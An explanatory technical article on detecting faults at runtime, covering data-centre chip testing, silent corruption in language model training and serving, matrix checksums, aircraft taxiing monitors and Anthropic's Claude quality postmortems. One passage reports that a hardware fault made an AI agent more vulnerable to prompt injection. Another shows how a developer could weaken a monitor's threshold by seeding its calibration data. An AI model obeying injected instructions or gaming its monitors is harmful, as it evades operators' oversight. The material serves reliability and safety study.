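Meta's other method, Ripple, tests servers while they are in production. It runs tests alongside the live work, each lasting at most hundreds of milliseconds. These tests also have known answers. Because a badly timed test could slow down a service, Meta's engineers first measured how much testing each type of work could tolerate. For each service, they can change the length and frequency of the tests or switch them off.

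Both methods are probes. Dixit and colleagues compared them on one family of processor defects, and Meta (2022) published the same comparison with some further details.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 68 million in about three years | 2.5 billion a month |
| Computing time | 4 billion seconds in about three years | 100 million seconds a month |
| Share of all detected faults that it found | 93% | 77% |
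| Share that only it found | 23% | 7% |
| Time needed to find the 70% that both found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Fleetscanner uses about 110 million seconds of computing time a month, similar to Ripple's 100 million. (Meta's post also gives the Ripple figure as a total for about two years, which would mean Ripple uses far less time than Fleetscanner.) For a fleet of a million servers, 100 million seconds a month is 100 seconds per server, or 0.004 percent of each server's time. These figures exclude the longer maintenance that Fleetscanner causes and the engineering work behind both tools.

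Fleetscanner finds faults that need long or disruptive tests. However, it tested each machine only about once every 180 days, so a fault would corrupt data for 90 days on average even if the next test was certain to catch it. Ripple is faster and catches some faults that appear only when a chip keeps switching between different kinds of work, which a long, continuous test does not reproduce.

An operator that can test each machine for an average of one second per day could run a 60-second test every 60 days or a one-second test daily. If the long test never misses, it finds a fault after 30 days on average. The daily test takes about 10 days if each run has a 10 percent chance of catching the fault, and about 100 days if the chance is 1 percent. If the chip fails only after half a minute of continuous heavy work, the short test will never find the fault. An operator that does not know which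 faults its chips have needs both kinds of test.

The percentages in the table count only faults that at least one method found, so they may overstate the true detection rates. Ripple caught 70 of every 93 faults that Fleetscanner found, or about three-quarters. If it also caught three-quarters of the faults Fleetscanner missed, the 7 that only Ripple found would imply about 2 more that both missed. But engineers adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so the two probably tend to miss the same faults.

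Google's figures suggest that planned tests can miss many defective machines. On one type of server, tests before deployment found 12 percent of the defective machines that Google eventually found, and later tests found another 29 percent. Google found 49 percent by investigating crashes and other suspicious events, and the last 10 percent through checks that programmers had built into important services. These figures cover all defects, including those that cause crashes, so the pattern for silent faults may differ. Google's Spanner database has such checks, and according to *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* (2022), Spanner detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week.

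Meta (2025) describes Hardware Sentinel, a runtime monitor that looks for processor cores on which programs fail unusually often, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41 percent. Fleetscanner now tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, cutting the average wait for a test from 90 days to about 23 to 30.

### Training a language model on faulty chips

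A language model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts a little at each step. Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips that share their results, so a wrong value from one can reach all the others. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, about 16 of which would be faulty at a rate of one in a thousand. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini's training.

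Meta describes two common results of these errors during training. In one, an error produces a "not a number" (NaN) value, which spreads through later calculations until training visibly halts. In the other, the chip miscalculates how the weights should change, but the value looks plausible. Training then seems to progress when it does not, and engineers may take weeks or months to notice.

Most research on these effects injects artificial errors, but Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their software made healthy machines produce exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

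Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst, nearly 3 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while some machines made no errors in that calculation. One machine ran for 450 training steps without a detectable error before it began making them. During training from scratch, the loss (the error score that engineers normally watch) was almost identical on healthy and faulty machines, even as the models' weights diverged.

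That drift was often harmless. The researchers also used the machines to fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on specific tasks. On a reading test called CosmosQA, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8 percent, and those from most faulty machines scored within about a point of it. Their answers differed from the healthy machine's model on roughly 5 percent of questions, but so did those of a model that had seen the training data in a different order. One faulty machine, whose loss jumped near the end of training, produced a model that scored zero on CosmosQA, though its models for two other tests were normal. An engineer would have noticed the jump in loss, but a good score on one task would not have shown that the machine was safe to use for another.

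The method of checking also affected how often errors occurred. One machine rarely erred when the researchers compared every intermediate result, which reduced the load on its chips, but it erred at every step when they compared results only once per step. A check can therefore hide a fault by reducing the load on the chip.

More recent work looks for corruption during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a lightweight check for harmful weight updates. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a monitor that repeats a training step when it suspects an error. The monitor caught 71 percent of injected faults in one small model and 63 percent in another, and raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps. It caught about 42 percent of faults that changed 10 values, compared with 82 percent of those that changed 100,000.

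At that rate, a run of a million steps would produce about 600 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real faults. This hardly matters here, because each false alarm only causes one step to be repeated, and together the repeats add about 0.06 percent to the run. The false alarm in Pony.ai's car was much more harmful because the response was so drastic.

### Normal-looking answers from a faulty model

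Once a model is in use, a faulty chip can affect everyone whose requests it handles. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped a single bit at a time while three small language models worked on 13 sets of tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on mathematics and coding.

The timing of a fault mattered most. In multiple-choice tests, a fault could change the answer if it occurred while the model was producing its first token (a word or part of a word), but faults during later tokens made almost no difference. Errors in the last three or four layers of a model did more damage than errors in the early layers, which often faded as later layers processed them. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which takes much less computation than repeating a whole answer.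 This would not catch a defect that produced the same wrong token both times.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped. They chose two because the error correction in modern graphics chips can repair only one flipped bit. In a test of smart-home commands, the faults lowered accuracy from 75.6 to 71.4 percent.

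Some failures were obvious. The model sometimes repeated one token until it reached its output limit, which accounted for nearly all of the extra text the faults caused. A monitor could catch this by watching for repetition. Agents also corrected some of their own mistakes. With the main model tested, they completed the task in 24 percent of runs with an incorrectly formatted command. A check on format or grammar would miss other errors, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a transaction, because the output was fluent and correctly formatted.

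One fault made the model easier to attack without making it worse at ordinary tasks. Rubey and colleagues tested it with prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The attacks' success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent, and from 57 to 92 percent in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, while the model's success rate at ordinary tasks went from 56 to 58 percent. The researchers picked this fault because it had already led to one successful attack, and random faults had almost no effect on attacks on average. Still, an operator who tested this model only on ordinary tasks would have missed the vulnerability.

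Real defects may behave differently from these artificial ones. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that single flipped bits are a minority of the errors in detailed simulations of graphics chips, and that simpler methods of injecting errors can give wrong estimates of how well a system copes with them. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million simulator-hours to map more realistic error patterns in a data-centre chip.

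For models in service, Meta proposes recording the normal range of outputs from each neuron, one of the model's small computing units, and checking for outputs outside that range. Because these checks take a lot of computation, an operator would run them on only a sample of requests.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1984 Huang and Abraham introduced a way to check the result without repeating the multiplication. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

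The check calculates the sum of each row of *C* in two ways:

- Adding up the rows of *C* gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.
- Adding up the rows of *B* gives 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of *C* adds up to 97 instead of 93. The mismatch of 4 shows that the row has an error, but not which column it is in. A second checksum, which *V-ABFT* (2026) describes, multiplies each entry by its column number before adding. The second row should give 43 + 2 × 50 = 143 but gives 151, a mismatch of 8. Dividing 8 by the first mismatch of 4 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it. The correction works only if the row has a single error.

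The full product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the basic check adds less than 0.1 percent to the arithmetic. The actual slowdown can be larger. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* cites an average of 8.89 percent for one version of the check on graphics chips.

The check cannot detect errors that were already in the inputs. If a fault in memory changes the 8 in *B* to a 9 before the multiplication starts, both calculations use the 9 and agree. Rubey and colleagues injected this kind of fault. Catching it requires a checksum of the weights computed before the fault, like the memory checksums in a car's processor.

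Rounding is another problem. With whole numbers, the two sums match exactly, but AI chips commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The sums then differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so engineers must set a limit on the difference they allow. The usual formula for this limit does not work for large matrices in bfloat16. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured about 80 million row sums on a working chip and set the limit to give an estimated one false alarm per million matrix multiplications.

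With that limit, the check caught 76 percent of single-bit errors in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size. Khosla's target, set in advance, was 90 percent. The check caught none of 600 errors in the least significant digits, although these may also matter least. Even one false alarm per million multiplications can be a lot. One of the models that Huang and colleagues tested performs about 128 multiplications with its weights for each token, so the check would raise a false alarm about every 7,800 tokens.

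The results were worse on real faulty hardware. Ma and colleagues added checksums to training on their 15 machines, using a more precise number format so that the usual limit would apply. The checksums raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the other 14. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors were too small to stand out from rounding, that they happened outside the matrix multiplications, or that the extra work of checking made the chips err less often.

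Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the work on other hardware may be the best way to detect silent corruption. Large training runs already use many copies of the model, each working on different data. A spare copy could check the others in turn, repeating one copy's work at each step and comparing the results. In a run with 100 copies, this would add about 1 percent more computation and check each copy once every 100 steps. The machine that ran correctly for its first 450 steps would have passed its first four checks.

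## TaxiNet: a monitor around a neural network that steers an aircraft

A neural network can misread an image even when a checksum confirms that the chip multiplied correctly. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway. Since 2020, several research groups have used it to study runtime monitors.

TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between its nose and the centreline in degrees. A simple steering rule then turns the aircraft back towards the line, more sharply when the estimated errors are larger. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a closed loop, in which the aircraft moves, the camera takes a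 new image and the network estimates again. One misread image can therefore bring the aircraft to a place where the next image is harder to read.

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) tested the network in a flight simulator, on a small Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. The aircraft counts as off the runway once it is 10 metres from the centreline, which takes about six seconds if it starts on the centreline with a heading error of 20 degrees. They worked out which of about a million combinations of starting position and heading would end with the aircraft off the runway. Compared with a perfect network, TaxiNet did particularly badly near the runway's edges when the aircraft faced away from the centreline, because little of the runway is then in the camera's view.

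In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues had already searched for conditions in which Boeing's system steered the aircraft off the runway, and then retrained the network. Retraining can remove known failures. A monitor is also supposed to help with failures nobody has found yet.

### The Simplex design

The usual way to put a monitor around an unproven controller is the Simplex design, which control engineers proposed in 1998. It has four steps:

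1. A capable but unproven controller does the work. Here that is TaxiNet with its steering rule.
2. A monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods, tracks whether the aircraft or the network stays within set limits.
3. If either crosses a limit, a switch gives control to a simple, trusted controller, which may do no more than brake.
4. When the aircraft is safe again, the switch may return control to the first controller. This needs a margin, or control will flip back and forth.

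Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, explains its main requirements. The monitor, the switch and the trusted controller must meet the level of assurance that the unproven controller would otherwise have needed. Every condition in which the aircraft will operate also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a trusted controller that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for snow, for example, the aircraft may not taxi in snow. A developer who meets these requirements can update the unproven controller after certification with few changes to the certificate. The monitor should limit the harm from a faulty update.

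The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the trusted controller starts braking half a second after the alarm, at 1 metre per second squared, and the aircraft is heading 20 degrees away from the centreline. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft travels 2.5 metres before braking starts and 12.5 metres while braking, moving 5.1 metres sideways in total. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm before the aircraft is 4.9 metres from the centreline, even though the edge is 10 metres from it. At half the speed, the aircraft moves only 1.5 metres sideways, so the limit is 8.5 metres. If the position measurement can be wrong by a metre, both limits must be a metre closer to the centreline.

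Stopping is not always safe, so the fallback must also end somewhere safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that loses its ability to detect obstacles and lands at once, possibly in a tree or on a road. The paper's controller plans two courses at every step, one for the delivery and one that reaches a safe landing area without the obstacle detector. The drone flies only where the second course exists, so it may have to take a longer route on every flight, even when nothing fails.

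### The 2020 experiments

Collins Aerospace and three research partners built a run-time assurance system around Boeing's taxiing network for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes its four monitors:

- The GPS monitor estimates the cross-track error by adding up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system prefers this estimate.
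- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate, and serves when the other two are unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data.

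The system uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, then commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the system makes fewer needless stops. The confidence monitor's role is limited to helping the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

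To imitate a defect, the team trained two versions of the network badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and the other was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs, with no count of runway departures or needless stops, so the experiments show that the design can work but not how often it does.

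Sinha and colleagues later trained such a network on data from clear mornings and simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates were good enough until the rain began, then immediately deteriorated, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. The researchers report that their own method, which combines a monitor with a planned fallback, kept the aircraft safe with a low rate of false alarms.

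### Scoring an unusual image

Rain is an example of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one that differs from the network's training data. An OOD detector gives stranger inputs higher scores and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold.

The simplest scores measure distance from normal data. Real detectors compare many features at once, but suppose one uses only an image's average brightness. If healthy images average 120 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is the number of standard deviations from 120. An image with a brightness of 110 scores 1.0, and one at 95 scores 2.5.

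Other scores come from the network itself. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting points and measured how much their answers varied. The answers vary little if the five versions put the aircraft at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 metres from the line. If they put it at −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4 metres, at least four are wrong. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) also tried a method that calculates how small changes to the network's weights would alter its answer. This method gives an image a high score if the answer depends on combinations of weights that mattered little for the training images.

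Engineers can set the threshold from healthy data alone. Suppose they score 19 new healthy images with the brightness detector, and the three highest scores are 1.6, 1.8 and 2.3. For a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent, they multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and use the 18th-lowest score, 1.8, as the threshold. The next healthy image is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and two of those are above the threshold, so its chance of causing a false alarm is 2 in 20. With this threshold, the image that scored 2.5 raises an alarm.

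This works for any score, even a bad one, but only if later healthy images come from the same conditions as the 19. It also doesn't give a detection rate, because the engineers have not used any images of failures.

The developer usually chooses the healthy images, so the developer can easily manipulate the threshold. If the developer adds two dark images that score 3.0 to the healthy set, the same rule sets the threshold at 3.0, and the image that scored 2.5 passes. The aircraft will stop less often, and anyone who sees only the target of 10 percent will not notice the change.

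A false-alarm rate of 10 percent per image would in any case be useless on an aircraft that processes 25 images a second. One false alarm an hour requires a rate of 1 in 90,000, and the rule then needs about 90,000 healthy images. Consecutive images also resemble each other, so false alarms come in bunches. Engineers can instead set the threshold using the highest score from each of many healthy runs, which limits the share of healthy runs with any false alarm.

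### Familiar images misread, odd ones read correctly

An OOD detector measures whether an image is unusual, which doesn't tell the operator whether the aircraft is in danger. Chakraborty and colleagues found a starting point from which, on a clear morning, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same point. From another starting point, darkness hid the centreline, and the aircraft left the runway at night but not in the morning.

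Some changes that look large to a person had little effect on TaxiNet. Overcast skies gave almost the same set of dangerous starts as clear ones, because TaxiNet averages and shrinks each image before processing it, which removes much of the difference in colour. The aircraft's own shadow, which fell across the camera's view in the evening, also had little effect. A detector that raised an alarm at every cloud or shadow would stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

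Disagreement between networks was also an unreliable sign of danger. In some dangerous positions, all five of Gupta and colleagues' networks gave similar wrong answers, probably because they had been trained on the same data. Near the middle of the range of positions and headings, they often disagreed even though the aircraft was safe.

Even a perfect detector of wrong estimates would not have solved the problem. Gupta and colleagues found starting points from which the aircraft recovered even though TaxiNet's estimate was badly wrong, and others from which a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. A position error of two metres may be harmless on the centreline but disastrous near the edge. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers should judge unusual inputs by their effect on the whole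 robot. Monitoring in practice seems to lag behind this advice. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring of machine learning focuses on the step in which a model produces its output, and that none of the sources they reviewed covered an entire system in production.

### Checking the network's internal signals

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a monitor that checks the values of neurons in TaxiNet's later layers. They extracted rules linking these values to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces values that match such a rule, the system discards the image and takes another. It aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections.

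Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed the monitor's check. TaxiNet identified the correct position zone, out of five, in 65.8 percent of the images that passed, compared with 62.4 percent of all images. It identified the correct heading zone, out of three, in 76 percent of the images that passed, compared with 70 percent of all images.

According to the published counts, TaxiNet misjudged the heading in 3,333 images, and the monitor rejected 1,143 of them, or 34 percent. It also rejected 840 of the 7,775 images with a correct heading, or 11 percent, although TaxiNet may have misjudged the position in some of those. The monitor is a weak check on any one image, but it adds almost no computation because the network already calculates the neuron values that the monitor uses.

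The researchers then put these rates into a mathematical model of the aircraft. In the model, the monitor lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway, and the probability of an abort was very small. The model assumes that each new image independently has a 17.9 percent chance of rejection, so ten rejections in a row would happen about once in 30 million attempts. In fog or with a dirty lens, however, the tenth image looks much like the first, so the rejections would not be independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no change in the kind of images the camera takes. It therefore measures only how well the monitor handles the ordinary errors of an unimpaired system.

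### A monitor trained on runway departures

Gupta and colleagues trained their monitor to predict danger directly. They calculated every starting state from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway, for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of weather. They then labelled 240,000 simulated images as dangerous or safe according to that calculation, and trained a second neural network to tell them apart. When this monitor flags an image, the aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second. If the flags continue, it eventually stops.

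In one test case, an aircraft steered by TaxiNet alone left the runway from 25.75 percent of the starting positions and headings considered. With the monitor, this fell to 18.24 percent in the 2023 study and to 14.83 percent in the 2024 version by Chakraborty and colleagues. Slowing down helps partly because the steering rule sets how far the aircraft turns each second, so a slower aircraft turns more per metre.

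Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, because an aircraft that starts beside the edge facing outwards will leave the runway even with perfect vision. The gentle fallback may explain others. At 25 images a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop even if the monitor flagged every image. The improvement may also look larger than it is, because the 2024 analysis covers only ten seconds. An aircraft that slows throughout travels 37.5 metres in that time instead of 50, so some starts may count as safe only because the aircraft has not yet reached the edge.

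Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the threshold. They used a ranking rule like the one above, but applied it to images of failures to guarantee a detection rate. Their test images showed five runways in an evening setting. The monitor's training data did not include that setting or two of the runways.

| Threshold | Detection rate, average | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, San Francisco, clear sky |
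|---|---|---|---|
| Common default | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Set for 99.5% detection on familiar conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3% |
| Reset with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0% |

The second threshold fell slightly short of its target because the evening images and two of the runways were new. Resetting the threshold brought it back to the target, but an operator would first have to collect and label images from each new place.

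Accuracy here is the share of all images that the monitor classified correctly. Under the second threshold, it missed about 0.1 percent of the dangerous images in San Francisco and raised false alarms on more than 27 percent of all images there, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. The researchers drew the images from a wide range of positions and angles, but an aircraft in normal service spends most of its time near the centreline, so the false-alarm rate in service could be quite different.

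### What a monitor is worth

To decide whether to install a monitor, an operator can compare the whole system with and without it on three measures: the hazard the monitor removes, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. These measures are a better guide than detection and false-alarm rates for single images, which are not enough to make the decision.

Suppose an aircraft without a monitor leaves the runway on 20 of 1,000 runs. Monitor A reduces this to 5 runs but also stops 50 runs that would have ended safely. Monitor B reduces it to 2 but makes 200 of these needless stops. Compared with A, B prevents three more runway exits and makes 150 more needless stops, or 50 for each additional exit prevented. That trade-off may be acceptable on an empty taxiway, but it may not be on a busy runway, where a stationary aircraft is itself a danger.

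The remaining hazard has to include any accidents the monitor causes, such as the Pony.ai crash. An alarm that comes too late to prevent a departure counts as a detection but does not reduce the hazard.

By these measures, Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor reduced the share of dangerous starts by 10.9 percentage points, to 14.8%. They do not report how many safe runs it slowed or stopped, so most of the lost availability is unknown. The known part is small, a drop in processing speed from 33 images a second to 25.

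### Shared blind spots

A monitor can fail in the same conditions as the system it watches, as happened with TaxiNet. One test runway had yellow lines, which caused the network to fail. The learned monitor predicted those failures poorly because its training images contained no yellow lines. It also made most of its mistakes close to the boundary between safe and dangerous starts, where two nearly identical images can lead to different outcomes.

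A monitor can lose most of its benefit when it and the network fail for the same reason. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 percent of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, a dangerous error gets through on one run in 100,000. If half the errors come from something the monitor can never detect, one gets through on about one run in 2,000.

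One option is to use a different sensor. Darkness, rain and yellow paint do not affect GPS the way they affect a camera. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a fallback that took position and heading from a simulated, noisy GPS-like signal whenever the monitor flagged an image, and the set of dangerous starts shrank considerably. But the fallback still relied on the camera-based monitor to decide when to switch. In Cofer's design, the GPS monitor can itself command the aircraft to slow down or stop, which avoids this weakness.

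Separate sensors are rarely fully independent. In Cofer's system, the computer-vision monitor corrects the GPS monitor's position and can supply the inertial monitor's starting point, so one misread line could cause errors in all three. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that duplicate parts may share software, communications or calibration. The inertial monitor also drifts. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

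A monitor can also check the network's estimates against physical limits. At 5 metres per second and 25 images a second, the aircraft moves at most 20 centimetres between images. If TaxiNet's estimate of the cross-track error jumps by three metres from one image to the next, at least one estimate is wrong, regardless of the weather or the training data. This check would miss an error that builds up slowly, such as one caused by following the wrong line. A monitor can instead track the aircraft itself, without using the network's output. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a set boundary, whatever the cause.

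These replies work well for taxiing because the danger is easy to define and other instruments can measure it. Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. GPS can show that an aircraft is leaving the runway, but a car needs a different kind of sensor to detect a pedestrian its camera has missed. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect something in the road, but software must then determine whether the car should brake for it, and that software may need a monitor too.

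## Claude's quality losses in 2025 and 2026 and the tests that missed them

An aircraft monitor can check a neural network's estimate against GPS, but no instrument measures whether a chatbot would have answered better last week. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has twice published a postmortem (an engineering account of what went wrong) after weeks of user complaints that Claude had got worse. The users were right both times, and Anthropic's own tests had missed most of the faults.

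Some users had complained similarly in April 2024, when they thought that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. In a comment quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging file, and that the company saw nowhere "where drift could happen". His reply was about the model's weights, which none of the six faults in the two postmortems changed. A bit-by-bit comparison with the released file would have passed throughout. The faults were in the software around the model, which directs each request to a server, picks words from the model's output, and adds instructions and earlier conversation to what the user typed.

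### Three server faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. At the time, the company ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sold it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

On 5 August, some requests for Sonnet 4, the mid-sized model, began going by mistake to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. The error at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's service it never passed 0.18 percent. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had deployed the fix everywhere by 18 September.

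About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning a user who reached a wrong server would probably stay on it. Suppose 0.8 percent of requests go wrong. If the system picks a new server for each request, a user who sends 100 requests has a 55 percent chance of at least one bad answer, but hardly anyone gets more than three. If it always keeps a user on the same server, one user in 125 gets 100 bad answers and the rest get none. The real routing was somewhere in between, so some users had good reason to be angry while others saw nothing wrong.

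On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. The faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

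The remaining fault involved a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip. Claude's software calculated token probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because TPUs run those faster. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4126, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.4121. If one step records the maximum as 0.4126 and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value reaches that maximum, it discards the top token. Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token because of such a mismatch, and had added a workaround.

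In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, rather than small errors among the least likely tokens, which would have done little harm. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

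The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same question could get a normal answer once and a bad one the next time. Anthropic says the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test on an engineer's own computer would have passed. The company confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, its small model, and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. It also withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' complaints matched the symptoms, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

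### Three product changes, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a second wave of complaints to changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who connected their own software directly to the models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem in writing before it acts. More effort usually gives better results, but at the high setting the wait was sometimes so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had detected the loss in this case. Medium did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster, and the company thought the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company added notices and made the setting easier to change. Most people still stayed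 on medium, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

The change of 26 March was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after a break. Each request includes the conversation so far, with the model's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of it for a while so that they need not process it all again. By the time a user has been away for an hour, that copy has gone. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once at that point, to shorten the text, and then carry on normally. Because of a bug, it did this instead:

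1. When the user returned, Claude Code kept only the latest block of reasoning and deleted the rest.
2. It repeated the deletion at every later turn of the session.
3. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, so reasoning about the current task disappeared too.
4. The deletions meant that the processed copy no longer matched, so the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

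The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. It repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the text that precedes the user's messages. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between uses of tools and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), one Reddit user claimed that it was still in the prompt after that date, but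 nobody seems to have confirmed this.

### Why users noticed first

The faults lasted from four days to about five weeks, and most of them showed only under particular conditions.

| Fault | Days until fixed | What a test needed in order to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 30 | Requests sent through the live routing system |
| Corrupted tokens | 8 | A search for characters that did not belong |
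| Compiler fault | About 10 (Haiku 3.5) or 18 (Opus 3) | Google's chips, at certain batch sizes |
| Lower effort | 34 | Nothing: the company knew of the loss and accepted it |
| Erased reasoning | 15 | The public version, in a session left idle for an hour |
| Brevity instruction | 4 | A broader set of test tasks |

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran standard benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of users. According to a passage of the postmortem quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), the 2025 benchmarks "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming task can end with working code even if the model made a mistake along the way. A test that scores only the final code does not measure the wasted time, but the user still notices it.

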